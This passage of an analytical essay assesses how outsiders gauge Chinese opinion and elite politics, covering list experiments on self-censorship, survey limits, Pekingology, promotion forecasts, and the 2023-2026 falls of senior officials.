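| Township | 43.6 | 61.5 | 70.2 |

In 2016, 93 percent of respondents said they were satisfied with the central government, but about two-thirds of them were only "fairly satisfied". The share who were "very satisfied" had fallen from 45.0 percent in 2009 to 31.6 percent, although the combined share had hardly changed.

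Respondents criticized some things. In 2011, 55 percent described local officials as unclean. In a separate 2016 survey on the environment, two-thirds said they would definitely or probably consider joining a protest against air pollution in their city. Their ratings of the local air matched the pollution that monitors recorded on the same day, so they seem to have taken the questions seriously.

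But it is safer to complain about a township government than about the central government. Chinese people tend to trust national politicians more than local ones, the reverse of the American pattern. They may really think better of the central government, or they may be more careful when they talk about it, and the survey's direct questions cannot separate these explanations. The survey also left out migrants and ended in 2016, so it doesn't cover opinion during or after Covid.

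### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people reveal a view without stating it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list she agrees with, but not which ones. One group sees only harmless statements, and the other sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.7, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

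This privacy makes the estimate less precise, because people's counts also vary with their opinions of the harmless statements. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the standard deviation of the counts is 1. The 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(1² ÷ 1,000 + 1² ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.088

The estimate is therefore 60 percent, give or take about 9 points. A direct question to all 2,000 people would have a margin of error of about 2 points. The list experiment would need roughly 17 times as many people to match that.

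A direct question can therefore be the better choice even if some people lie. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compares the two methods. According to its errata, in a survey of 1,000 people the list experiment is more accurate only if lying would distort the direct answer by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points.

The method also depends on people counting honestly. Someone who agrees with nothing on the longer list should answer zero, but that would reveal that she rejects the sensitive statement. If she is afraid, she may answer one, and the researchers will count her as a supporter. Good lists mix popular and unpopular items so that few people have to answer zero. In a 2018 survey, the political scientists Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang asked people how many of four groups they trusted: neighbors, schoolmates or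 colleagues, drug users, and the police. Most people presumably trust at least one of these.

Adding a statement must not change how people count the others, either. This turns out to be a serious problem.

### What the Chinese experiments found

Wenfang Tang, another political scientist, included a list experiment in the Chinese part of the World Values Survey, which interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face in 2012 and 2013. Asked directly, 92 percent of respondents said they trusted the central government. The list experiment put the figure at 88 percent, which suggests that very few respondents lied.

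Later studies found much more self-censorship. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in an online survey and found that direct questions overstated support by 16 to 22 percentage points. In the version they published the next year, the gap for confidence in the central government was about 25 points.

Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people online between April and June 2018, just after China removed the term limit on its presidency. Compared with their list experiment, their direct questions overstated trust in the central government by about 14 points and in local government by about 5. The central government's lead over local government was 18 points in the direct questions and about 10 in the list experiment, so caution may explain a good part of the pattern in the Ash Center surveys.

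In June 2020, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick surveyed about 2,000 people online, and they surveyed another 2,000 that November. They used quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. When asked directly, more than 90 percent of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping. In the list experiments, estimated support ranged from about 50 to 70 percent, depending on the question. The researchers' 2024 paper gives the average overstatement as 28.5 percentage points in its introduction and 25.5 in its conclusion.

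| Study and question | Direct | List | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13: trust in central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Robinson and Tannenberg: four questions on the regime | – | – | 16 to 22 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018: trust in central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018: trust in local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018: removal of the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |
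| Carter and co-authors, 2020: support for Xi | About 95% | 65 to 70% | 25 to 30 |
| Carter and co-authors, 2020: China's system of government is best | 85 to 89% | Just over 50% | About 35 |

Chance could explain some of the disagreement. If each gap has a margin of error of about 9 points, the difference between two gaps has a margin of about 12, so a gap of 14 points in one study and 25 in another could reflect the same amount of lying.

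The questions also differ. Trusting the central government "to do what is right" is not the same as thinking that China has the best possible system. A person could easily hold the first view and not the second. Nicholson and Huang's result on the term limit shows that people who trust a government may still dislike one of its decisions. (Their direct figure leaves out people who answered "neither support nor oppose". In the list experiment, only 44 percent of that group supported the removal.)

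Tang's small gap comes from the earliest survey, which was also the only one done face to face. People may have become more afraid under Xi, or they may behave differently online. Because the period and the method changed together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Carter and his co-authors give two other reasons to doubt Tang's figure. Tang's list included statements that others could check, such as attending a sports match every week. Interviewers on other surveys had also seen people count the items on their fingers, which gives away their answers.

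Online survey samples tend to be younger and better educated than the population, although Carter and his co-authors used quotas to reduce this. Respondents may also suspect that the police monitor their computers. Blair and colleagues argue that people hide their views only if they think someone could learn their answer, would dislike it and could punish them for it. A villager might fear the local official who introduced the interviewer, while someone answering on a phone might fear a censor.

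### Why people seemed to hide their support for Fidel Castro

Carter and colleagues considered their estimates an upper limit on support for the Party, because some frightened people probably lie even in a list experiment. Evidence from Russia suggests the estimates could instead be too low.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used list experiments in 2015 and concluded that Russians' support for Vladimir Putin was mostly sincere. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023) reports that when they repeated the experiments in 2020 and 2021, his support was 9 to 23 points lower in the list experiments than in direct answers. Fear may not explain this gap, because they also found one for Fidel Castro, the dead Cuban leader, whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about. In March 2021, 56 percent supported Castro when asked directly and only 34 percent in the list experiment. The gap for Leonid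 Brezhnev, the former Soviet leader, was the same size.

This is probably because people undercount when a list gets longer. If Chinese respondents undercount as much as Russians did, a gap of more than 20 points could appear even if nobody lied. Lists of statements did even worse than lists of politicians. In June 2022, one such list put support for Castro 31 points lower than direct questioning did. Carter and his co-authors also used lists of statements. They concluded that Chinese people hide their views far more than Russians do, based on a comparison with the small gap found in Russia in 2015. The later Russian results undermine that comparison.

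Undercounting cannot explain everything, because it lowers estimates and one of the Chinese estimates went up. When Carter and co-authors asked people who would not join a protest whether they were afraid of the consequences or supported the government's policies, only 8 percent chose fear. In the list experiment, nearly 40 percent of respondents said that fear of repression kept them from protesting.

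Careless clicking is unlikely to explain the full increase from 8 to 40 percent. People who pick numbers at random push every estimate toward 50 percent, but about three-quarters of respondents would have had to do this, and the researchers got similar results after removing people who seemed inattentive. The difference in wording is a stronger objection. The direct question made people choose between fear and support, so someone who felt both could honestly choose support. In the list, she could agree with the statement about fear without denying that she liked the government's policies. The increase is therefore good evidence that more people are afraid than say so, but the true difference may be smaller than 32 points.

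Together, the experiments suggest that direct questions exaggerate support for China's central government, but that most people did support it, at least in 2018 and 2020. A more exact figure would require list experiments in China with a harmless item like Castro, to measure the undercounting.

This exaggeration fits results from elsewhere. The *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* reports that people in authoritarian countries overstated their support by an average of 14.2 points across 21 studies. That average also comes from list experiments and may include some undercounting.

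Researchers also disagree about who hides their views. Robinson and Tannenberg found the largest gaps between direct answers and list experiments among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. Xiaoxiao Shen and Rory Truex, who measured how often people skip sensitive questions, also found more reticence among women, but found it among older people and the lower and middle classes as well. In the surveys by Carter and his co-authors, ethnic minorities seemed more supportive than the Han majority when asked directly and less supportive in the list experiments. Because these findings conflict, analysts cannot correct a direct survey by adjusting the answers of a few groups.

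Another method, meant to bypass deliberate answers, uses a computer to measure how quickly people associate the government with good or bad words. Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, in *In Government We Trust*, found that the Chinese public has an automatic trust in government. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, treats this as evidence that fear does not explain the high trust in ordinary surveys. But Huang and colleagues also found that people's automatic trust was unrelated to the trust they reported, so the test cannot confirm that a particular person's survey answer was honest. Carter and his co-authors add that someone who has learned to be afraid may associate the government with good words out of habit.

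### The fall of Shanghai's Party chief

A political shock during a survey gave researchers a way to study lying without a list. On the evening of September 25, 2006, state television announced that the Party had dismissed Chen Liangyu, Shanghai's popular Party secretary, over alleged corruption. Many foreign journalists thought the national leader, Hu Jintao, was removing a rival in a power struggle. Interviewers from Renmin University in Beijing were in the middle of a national survey. They had interviewed 119 people in Shanghai before the announcement, and they interviewed another 281 after it.

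Jiang and Yang (2016), in *Lying or Believing?*, compared the two groups, using other provinces to account for nationwide changes. They looked at three statements with an obvious loyal answer, including one that following the government can never be wrong, and three less sensitive questions: how happy people were, whether courts always side with the government in major cases, and who had gained most in the past ten years.

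After the purge, agreement with the loyal statements rose by 14 to 32 percent of a standard deviation. But happiness fell by 51 percent of a standard deviation, and belief in the courts' independence by 42 percent of one. If the case had convinced people that officials were corrupt, they might have become more likely to name officials as the biggest winners, but there was no significant increase. Jiang and Yang concluded that many people in Shanghai were professing support for a decision that upset them.

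This is more convincing because, after the purge, people expressed more support to older interviewers than to younger ones, and they could more easily mistake older interviewers for officials. There was no clear sign of this difference before the purge.

The study's weakest step is treating unhappiness as opposition. A person who believed Chen was corrupt might still be unhappy about it, or worry that Beijing would treat Shanghai badly. The earlier group was small, and all 400 people came from five districts. Even if the interpretation is right, the study measures a change during a frightening few weeks. It cannot show how much people in Shanghai lied in an ordinary month, or whether people elsewhere lied.

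### Falling faith in hard work

Surveys that repeat the same questions can be useful even if people exaggerate, as long as they exaggerate by about the same amount each time. The sociologist Martin Whyte and his colleagues asked people across China about inequality and opportunity in 2004, 2009 and 2014. Most people thought hard work was rewarded, and they tended to blame poverty on a lack of ability or effort. These results surprised foreigners who expected anger at the gap between rich and poor.

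Whyte, Scott Rozelle and Michael Alisky repeated the questions in 2023 and found a much gloomier public. The share who agreed that effort is always rewarded in China had fallen from around 60 percent in the earlier surveys to about 28 percent. The share who said their family was better off than five years before had fallen from about 77 percent in 2014 to about 39 percent. People had also become more likely to blame poverty on unequal opportunity.

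The 2023 survey was online, while the earlier ones were face to face, so some of the change may come from a different sample or from people answering more freely online. But these differences are unlikely to explain a fall of more than 30 points on both questions. Fear is also an unlikely explanation, because if people had become more afraid of criticizing the country since 2014, their answers should have become more positive.

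Other surveys since the pandemic have had mixed results. In *China from the Ground Up*, Liu and Guang concluded from sixteen waves of surveys by the University of California San Diego that Covid and its management seemed to have seriously damaged the Party's legitimacy. They also found that Chinese people were very skeptical of the American system of government, so disappointment with the Party doesn't imply a wish to copy the United States.

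Dong, Kafura and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, report that the public was generally confident in a survey taken from April to June 2025, during a trade conflict with Washington and a property slump. This need not contradict the 2023 results. A worker may think that China is growing stronger and still doubt that she will share in the gains. She may also find it easier to tell a stranger that her family is struggling than that the national economy is in trouble.

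### What pollsters may ask

Foreigners can still commission surveys in China, but they cannot freely choose how to run them or what to ask. The Harvard Gazette reported in 2020 that foreign polling firms could not conduct surveys there directly, so Harvard relied on a Chinese company. Surveys for foreign clients need approval from the statistical authorities, which is why the Mintz Group's fine came from a statistics bureau. Jiang and Yang explain that institutions need official qualifications to run political surveys and must register them with the authorities. A firm that asks about a forbidden topic can lose its license.

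These rules affect which opinions foreigners hear about. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* describes a survey that asked only about foreign policy, to avoid sensitive domestic topics. The Council was still doing such work in 2025, when it ran a survey with the Carter Center, an American nonprofit. Foreigners may therefore get fairly regular evidence of what Chinese people think of trade or the United States, but little of what they think of Xi. Carter and his co-authors managed to ask about Xi and about protests through a private market research firm in 2020. That job would be riskier for a Chinese firm now, because the 2023 anti-espionage law covers a much vaguer range of data.

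### Sincere support under censorship

Even if everyone answered a survey honestly, their opinions would depend on the information they have, and censors control much of that information. In an experiment published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested what happens when this control weakens. They followed university students in Beijing for 18 months from late 2015 and gave some of them free software to get around the government's block on foreign websites.

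Free access alone changed very little. About half of the students never activated the software, and those who did hardly looked at foreign news. This fits Roberts's argument that a small inconvenience is enough to keep most people away from blocked sites.

Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to read foreign news by offering rewards for quizzes based on the Chinese edition of the New York Times. These students kept reading after the rewards stopped. They learned about events that Chinese media had censored, became more pessimistic about China's economy and trusted the government less. Some of their earlier support had probably been sincere but had depended on their not having this information.

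Chen and Yang studied students at elite universities, and older or less educated people might react differently to the same articles. The researchers also had to measure most of the change in attitudes by asking the students, who may have guessed what they hoped to hear. The students read foreign news in a calm period. In a crisis, as Kuran's theory suggests, people's private opinions may matter less than what they see others doing, which no survey can measure in advance.

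## Reading elite politics from public signals

Pollsters cannot interview Politburo members, who rarely say anything unscripted in public. To learn which leaders are rising, which are in trouble and what Xi Jinping intends, foreigners therefore study the Party's public signals, such as the wording of an editorial, the order of names in a news report or a leader's absence from a meeting. This practice, called Pekingology, went out of fashion as China opened up in the 1980s and has revived under Xi, who has closed off many other sources, as the historian Stefan Messingschlager explains in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

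Pekingologists have often noticed that an official was in trouble before Beijing announced it. They have been much less successful at explaining why the official was in trouble, or at judging the balance of power among top leaders.

### Wording in the Party press

*Valedictory*, Alice Miller's last article as general editor of the journal China Leadership Monitor, explains the logic of the oldest method, which is to infer political decisions from what a regime's media publish. American analysts developed it to study propaganda from Nazi Germany and later the Soviet Union. It assumes that a regime uses the media as a tool of policy, coordinates what they report and controls their content from the center. If so, editors' choices follow from political decisions, and an analyst can use those choices to infer the decisions.

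An analyst first works out the "line", the standard official position on a subject, and then checks each new speech and editorial for departures from it. For example, Chinese media always listed agriculture before industry in the country's "four modernizations" until February 1981, when they put industry first. Nobody explained the change, but every outlet made it, so it was clearly deliberate. The analyst gives more weight to a People's Daily editorial than to a signed opinion piece. If she can find the original of a speech or foreign report, she also checks what the Chinese editors left out.

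Commercial publishing has made it harder to read elite politics from public signals. China had 1,906 newspapers and 10,014 magazines in 2015, and many of them print whatever sells. Miller argues that television news and the Party's own papers have changed much less, and that their content is always authentic, even when it isn't true. Unlike a rumor, which could have come from anyone, a sentence in People's Daily certainly came from the Party, so the decision to print it is evidence about elite politics.

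Miller credits the method with detecting the early tensions between China and the Soviet Union and with following the turns of the Cultural Revolution. She does not count the times analysts read too much into a changed phrase, so her examples can't show how often the method is right.

Analysts can now learn less from public signals than they could under Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, when leaders carried on some of their disputes in People's Daily. Jessica Batke and Oliver Melton pointed out in a 2017 essay for the online magazine ChinaFile that the Party's papers no longer carry such arguments. Analysts can still see that the Party has changed its policy, but can seldom tell which leaders wanted the change.

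### Photographs and rankings

*On Photographs*, a 1971 article in the China Quarterly by the British scholar Roderick MacFarquhar, discusses official pictures of Chinese leaders as political evidence. An analyst notes who stands beside the top leader, whether the order has changed since the last picture, and who is missing. This method assumes that officials arrange people by rank, which is usually safe because the Party ranks its leaders formally. It also assumes that nobody is absent by accident, which is riskier because leaders travel and fall ill.

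Outsiders may not be able to tell why something happened even when they have clear video of it. In October 2022, foreign journalists at the Party congress filmed attendants leading Hu Jintao, Xi's elderly predecessor, away from his seat beside Xi. Xinhua said that Hu was unwell, while many foreigners thought Xi was humiliating him. Hu seems reluctant to leave in the video, but that could be because he was confused or because he was angry.

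### Career ties and factions

Another method uses officials' biographies to work out who is allied with whom. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu used it in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012) to explain the ranking of Central Committee members. They drew on Party announcements, which list alternate members by the number of votes they received. Officials with ties to top leaders tended to rank higher, as did those with more education and those from provinces that collected more revenue. The researchers found no sign that the Party rewarded economic growth.

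Researchers can't observe loyalty, so they have to define political ties using the official record. *Promotion through Connections* (2017) counts a provincial leader as connected to a Politburo member if the two worked in the same branch of the Party or government at the same time. *Uncovering Political Promotion in China* (2019) assumes that politicians who have worked together are closely related.

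Batke and Melton object that working together can also make people enemies. Analysts often placed Liu Yunshan, a former Standing Committee member, in the faction of the former leader Jiang Zemin, although his career fits the Communist Youth League group better. That group may also be less of a faction than it appears. The League promotes officials quickly, which helps them avoid age limits later in their careers, so many former members could reach the top without helping one another.

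Career ties are of some use in predicting promotions. Batke and Melton cite research by Franziska Keller, who found that an official's past and present coworkers predict promotion better than a shared university does. But a leader may promote a former colleague because the colleague is loyal or because the leader has seen him do good work. American presidents also bring trusted people with them to Washington, and those people are not usually called a faction.

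### Forecasting the 2022 Politburo

Jonghyuk Lee, a political scientist in Singapore, used machine learning to predict promotions from 251 pieces of information about each of 18,179 officials. His article on the method, *Machine learning applications to authoritarian selections*, reports accuracy about 20 percent higher than a conventional statistical model's. Lee also reported that his model correctly identified promotions at the vice-ministerial level 88 percent of the time, but those promotions had already happened.

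Forecasts of promotions can easily be accurate when promotions are rare. From 1993 to 2009, provincial leaders had a 7 percent chance of promotion in any given year, according to *Promotion through Connections*. Anyone who always predicted "no promotion" would have been right 93 percent of the time.

A forecast is a better test. In June 2022, four months before the Party congress, Lee (2022) named Li Xi, Li Qiang, Chen Min'er and Cai Qi as strong contenders for the new leadership. All except Chen joined the Standing Committee, and the fourth new member was Ding Xuexiang.

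A simple baseline for judging Lee's forecast is to pick the oldest eligible members. By custom, leaders aged 67 or younger at a congress could stay and those aged 68 or older retired, so nine Politburo members outside the Standing Committee were young enough to move up. Picking the four oldest, Chen Quanguo, Cai Qi, Li Hongzhong and Li Xi, would have got two right. Picking four of the nine at random would have got at least three right one time in six. Lee's forecast was better than the seniority rule, but a single congress can't show whether this was skill or luck.

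Lee did worse at predicting newcomers to the Politburo. *AI has spoken*, his letter to the South China Morning Post, listed five civilians whom the model favored for the remaining places. Only Chen Jining, whom the model had ranked 12th, got in. The official ranked first was not selected.

SinoInsider, a consultancy, has published its own score for its list "Normal General Secretary Version 1". The table compares these forecasts with the seniority rule, which keeps every member aged 67 or younger, makes an exception for Xi, and fills Standing Committee vacancies with the oldest eligible Politburo members.

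| What the forecast covered | Forecast | Seniority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lee: four contenders for the Standing Committee | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Lee: five civilian newcomers to the Politburo | 1 of 5 | No prediction |
| SinoInsider: whole Standing Committee | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| SinoInsider: whole Politburo | 16 of 24 | 10 of 24, with 10 seats left blank |

SinoInsider's result for the Standing Committee was only one name better than a rule anyone could apply in ten minutes. Its Politburo list was more impressive, because the rule cannot be used to predict newcomers. But the title "Version 1" suggests there were other versions, and publishing several lists would have given SinoInsider more chances to do well.

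Statistical models are probably weakest at predicting appointments to the top leadership, because they rely on past patterns, which Xi has broken. China Focus' *Xi Jinping will Break the Previous Pattern of Political Selection* predicted what would happen at the 2017 congress if the patterns of 1992 to 2012 continued, and did not present this as a forecast of the real result. Lee later found that Xi's choices for central posts departed from historical patterns but his choices for provincial posts did not. Such models may therefore be more useful for provincial officials than for the Politburo. *Beijingology 2.0* (2022) calls for combining statistical models with the traditional reading of signals.

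### Three men and three boxes

Batke and Melton mainly argue that the same facts often fit several explanations of Chinese politics. They ask the reader to imagine three men, each standing behind a plain closed box. The two men on the ends lift their boxes and carry them away, while the man in the middle takes hold of his but leaves it where it is. He may be weaker than the others, his box may be heavier, it may contain a bomb that will explode if he moves it, or he may never have meant to pick it up. Nobody can tell which without knowing what is in the boxes and what the men wanted.

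Foreigners usually describe Hu Jintao as a weak leader because he achieved few bold reforms, and Xi Jinping as a strong one because he has attacked corruption and reorganized the army. This comparison ignores the different circumstances the two men faced. Hu may have chosen to put off reforms during the global financial crisis. Xi took over after scandals involving two powerful politicians, Bo Xilai and Zhou Yongkang, had frightened the leadership, so his colleagues may have wanted a crackdown as much as he did.

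Batke and Melton make the same argument about Xi's title. In October 2016 the Party began to call him the "core" of its leadership, a title it had generally not used for Hu. Most observers concluded that Xi had won a political victory. Batke and Melton suggest that he may have demanded the title, but that the leaders may also have agreed on it together to make lower officials more obedient or to present a strong leader in a difficult period. At the other extreme, it could have meant that Xi was now as powerful as Mao or Deng. Newspapers would be likely to praise Xi in all of these cases, so their praise can't show which explanation is right.

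One recommendation is to keep every explanation that the evidence has not refuted. This is a useful warning against overconfidence, but it could leave an analyst with a long list of possibilities and no idea which to believe, because evidence can make an explanation very unlikely without disproving it.

### Strong leader or consensus?

To distinguish a dominant leader from one who acts for a consensus, analysts need evidence that is much more likely in one case than in the other. Official praise is not much more likely in either case. The best evidence would be a record of the leaders' discussions. Minutes in which Xi's colleagues proposed the "core" title would suggest consensus, while a leaked memo showing that they objected and lost would suggest dominance. Without such documents, the most useful evidence is a decision that hurts the people whose consent Xi would need if he shared power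 with them.

The end of presidential term limits was the first major test. In March 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the two-term limit on the state presidency. The margin means little, because the legislature approves almost everything the Party proposes. The presidency is also less powerful than Xi's position as Party leader, which never had a formal term limit. But the change made it much harder to argue that he planned to retire in 2022, or that the praise in 2016 and 2017 had only been about discipline among lower officials.

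In 2017, Batke and Melton predicted, with very little confidence, that the October Party congress would add Xi's ideas to the Party's constitution but break no major taboo, such as the unwritten limits on age and terms. They were right about the congress, but China abolished the presidential term limit five months later.

The 2022 congress was stronger evidence, because the departures from the seniority rule favored Xi. He took a third term as Party leader at 69. Premier Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, another Standing Committee member, left at 67, although they could have stayed under the old custom. Hu Chunhua, once a possible future leader, lost his Politburo seat at 59, while General Zhang Youxia, whom most analysts considered an ally of Xi, kept his at 72. A group of leaders who shared power would probably not have agreed to all this.

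By the end of 2022, Xi's control over top appointments was well established. This doesn't prove that he forced his colleagues to call him the "core" in 2016, since he may have gained much of his power afterward. It also doesn't show what he wants to do with that control.

### The reformer who wasn't

Many foreigners were wrong about Xi's aims when he took office. In January 2013 the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof predicted that Xi would revive economic reform and probably allow some political easing. Kristof also expected the release of Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned writer who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, but Liu died in custody in 2017.

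The optimists had some evidence. Xi's father had been a leading economic reformer, and in late 2013 the Central Committee approved an ambitious program to give markets a "decisive" role. But Xi did not necessarily share his father's politics, and a committee produced the program. Xi went on to support state-led industrial policy and only cautious reform of state companies. Batke and Melton offer several explanations: he may have been sincere but too weak to carry out the program, the early documents may have expressed other leaders' views, or his own views may have been contradictory from the start. Weakness is a less convincing explanation for the years after 2017, when he had more power, but the others remain possible.

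### Two rumors about Xi's fall

In September 2022, Xi returned from a summit in Uzbekistan and did not appear in public for more than a week. Social media users claimed that the army had put him under house arrest, and spread reports of canceled flights and a military convoy near Beijing. Messingschlager blames exile groups and sensationalist media for spreading the story. Xi reappeared at an exhibition on September 27 and began his third term less than a month later.

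Xi really was absent, but this may have been because China still required people arriving from abroad to quarantine. A coup would also have left other traces, yet the Party's newspapers continued to praise Xi and preparations for the congress went ahead.

In mid-2025, exile broadcasters and some American commentators claimed that Xi was losing power and that General Zhang Youxia now controlled the army. They pointed out that Xi had skipped a summit in Brazil and that generals he had promoted were disappearing. Some predicted that he would step down at a Party meeting that autumn. Xi was still in charge when the Central Committee met in October, and three months later Zhang was under investigation.

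The people who spread the rumor may still have been right that Xi and Zhang were in conflict, but if so, they were wrong about who was winning. A general could have disappeared because Xi removed a man who had disappointed him or because a rival removed Xi's man, so observers could not tell from the disappearances alone which was happening.

Miller had already warned about this kind of material in *Valedictory*. Hong Kong magazines had long printed inside stories about China's leaders, but their accounts of the same event often differed on basic facts, and some were demonstrably false. She presumed from her own experience that contacts who claimed to know what the leaders were doing had no such knowledge, and that those who refused to talk probably knew something.

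### When officials disappear

Qin Gang became foreign minister in December 2022 and was last seen in public on June 25, 2023. His ministry cited his health, then stopped explaining his absence. On July 25 the legislature's standing committee removed him without giving a reason. Foreign newspapers later reported that an extramarital affair during his time as ambassador in Washington had led to his removal, and others suspected a leak of secrets. No official has confirmed either story.

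The wording of a later announcement narrowed the possibilities a little. In July 2024 the Central Committee accepted the resignation of "Comrade" Qin from its ranks and confirmed the expulsion of Li Shangfu, a former defense minister, from the Party. Qin had evidently kept his Party membership, which suggests that the leaders judged his case less serious than Li's or wanted to treat it that way.

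The table shows what outsiders could have noticed before six officials fell.

| Official | Sign beforehand | First official confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Qin Gang, foreign minister | Unseen after June 25, 2023 | July 25, 2023 |
| Li Shangfu, defense minister | Unseen after August 29, 2023 | October 24, 2023 |
| General He Weidong, Politburo | Unseen after March 11, 2025 | October 17, 2025 |
| General Zhang Youxia, Politburo | Missed a meeting on January 20, 2026 | January 24, 2026 |
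| Ma Xingrui, Politburo | Unseen after late October 2025 | April 3, 2026 |
| Chen Jining, Politburo | None widely noticed | November 24, 2026 |

Five of the six had been conspicuously absent, for periods of four days to seven months. But this count includes only officials who fell, and analysts also need to count those who missed events and kept their jobs to judge how much an absence means. Thairath, a Thai news outlet, reported that four senior figures missed the meeting of January 20, 2026. Three of them, Zhang, Ma and General Liu Zhenli, were later confirmed to be under investigation. The fourth, Shi Taifeng, the head of the Party's personnel department, was not among the Politburo members known to have fallen by late November.

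Repeated absences mean much more than a single one. Suppose that 3 percent of senior officials are secretly in trouble at any time, that those in trouble miss 80 percent of major events, and that the others miss 5 percent. After one absence, the chance that an official is in trouble is:

(0.03 × 0.8) ÷ (0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.05) ≈ 0.33

After two absences, the probability rises to about 0.89 if the absences are unrelated. The percentages are invented, and a long illness could cause several absences in a row. Still, the calculation shows why analysts were right to take Ma's case more seriously than a single absence.

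Leaks can also give advance notice of investigations. On July 6, 2025, an account on the Chinese service WeChat posted the résumé of Zhou Xianwang, who had been mayor of Wuhan when Covid began. Two days later, investigators announced a case against him. *“预告”官员落马？* (汪 and 杨, 2026), a report for the state-run magazine Banyuetan, describes a market in which insiders leak news of coming cases and chat groups charge as much as 399 yuan for entry. Some accounts also invent affairs or exaggerate the corruption. The reporters cite cases in which an official announcement followed a résumé, but they don't say how many résumés led to nothing, so a posted résumé is a reason to watch an official but doesn't prove that he is under investigation.

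### Zhang Youxia

The Defense Ministry confirmed on January 24, 2026 that Zhang and Liu Zhenli were under investigation for suspected serious violations of discipline and law (Jiang 2026, *Senior military officials under investigation*, China Daily). Rumors about Zhang, the country's most senior general, had been circulating for weeks, and Bishop (2026) wrote in *PLA purges intensify*, in his newsletter Sinocism, that they "were true".

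The army's newspaper accused the two generals of serious political misconduct and of weakening the Party's control over the military. CECC's *China Monitor #3* (2026), published by a US congressional commission, notes that the article described even their corruption in political terms and gave no financial details. In the interview *China's top generals under investigation as country's leader clears out ranks* (Fadel, Fravel and Ruwitch, 2026), Taylor Fravel, a specialist on the Chinese military at MIT, concluded that the generals had defied Xi and posed a political threat. The Wall Street Journal reported a different accusation, that Zhang had passed nuclear secrets to the United States.

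The published evidence does not show what Zhang did. Defiance fits the official language best, but officials chose that language after deciding to remove him. A leader might make the same accusation to remove a general who was incompetent or had become too powerful.

### Ma Xingrui

Ma, a former rocket scientist, lost his post as Party secretary of Xinjiang on July 1, 2025. The announcement said he would receive another appointment. Caixin Global's *Aerospace Pioneer Turned Politburo Member Ensnared in China’s Anti-Graft Sweep* (2026) lists his later appearances, including a military parade in September. The Star's *Two senior Communist Party officials absent from top Chinese political event* (2026) reports that after the Central Committee's October meeting, he missed a Politburo study session in November and the main economic conference in December. His name was also missing from a ceremonial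 wreath at the end of the year.

Nye (2026), in the Journal of Democracy, wrote that the wreath "confirmed" Ma's fall. The wreath was strong evidence, but official confirmation came only on April 3, 2026. That announcement also showed that Ma did have a new job, as deputy head of the Party's group on rural policy. Observers who had taken the lack of a published appointment as a sign of trouble were right that he had fallen, but wrong that he had no new job.

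The Party expelled Ma Xingrui on July 14. Xinhua's *Ma Xingrui expelled from CPC, public office* (2026) lists bribes, cheap homes for relatives, and the exchange of power and money for sex. Prosecutors indicted him for bribery on November 5, according to AsiaOne's *China indicts ex-Politburo member Ma Xingrui for bribery* (2026).

These charges may be true and still not explain why investigators chose him or why they acted then. The Week's *The purge of Ma Xingrui and its political implications* (2026), an opinion article, links his fall to the purge of the army's missile force. Trivium China's *Politburo member Ma Xingrui under investigation* (2026) notes his ties to the aerospace industry, where many others had fallen, but adds that associates from his years in Guangdong and Xinjiang were in trouble too. The indictment covers his time as general manager of a state aerospace company as well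 as his government posts. This gives some support to the aerospace explanation but doesn't rule out a link to his associates in Guangdong and Xinjiang.

Analysts also drew different conclusions about Xi from the same purges. Nye thought Xi was cementing absolute control. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *China's graft drive 'has not worked,' analysts say* (2026) thought Ma's case showed that Xi's long campaign against corruption had failed. Both could be right, since a leader may be strong enough to dismiss anyone but bad at choosing honest subordinates.

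### Chen Jining

On November 24, 2026, Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) announced in two sentences, without details, that the Party's discipline inspectors were investigating Chen for suspected severe violations of discipline and law. Such an announcement generally means that the political career of an official of his rank is over, according to The Straits Times' *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports* (2026). Chen, an environmental scientist with a doctorate from Imperial College London, had been president of Tsinghua University and mayor of Beijing. He was the fourth Politburo member investigated since 2025.

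Bishop (2026), in *Another Politburo member goes down*, wrote that the "big rumor" in the weeks before Chen's fall had been about a different official, Yuan Jiajun, the Party secretary of Chongqing. He suggested that the rumor might have been a misdirection, or that Yuan might still fall later. Bishop did not know what Chen had done.

Chen may have taken bribes, offended Xi or lost out in maneuvering before the 2027 congress. His career gives little indication of which explanation is right. Shanghai's Party secretaries have often gone on to the Standing Committee, as Xi and Li Qiang did, so before November his post looked like a sign that he would rise.

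## Archives and leaks: checking old judgments against later disclosures

Outsiders who try to explain a purge seldom find out whether they were right. But for some events of the Mao years, historians can now compare what visitors, journalists and spies concluded at the time with censuses, Party files and foreign governments' records that have since become available.

### A famine that visitors missed

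Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialize China within a few years. Officials moved peasants into large communes and competed to report record harvests. In one year, according to a reference article from EBSCO, the government claimed 375 million tons of grain when farmers had produced about 200 million. The state based its share of the harvest on such claims, and villagers starved.

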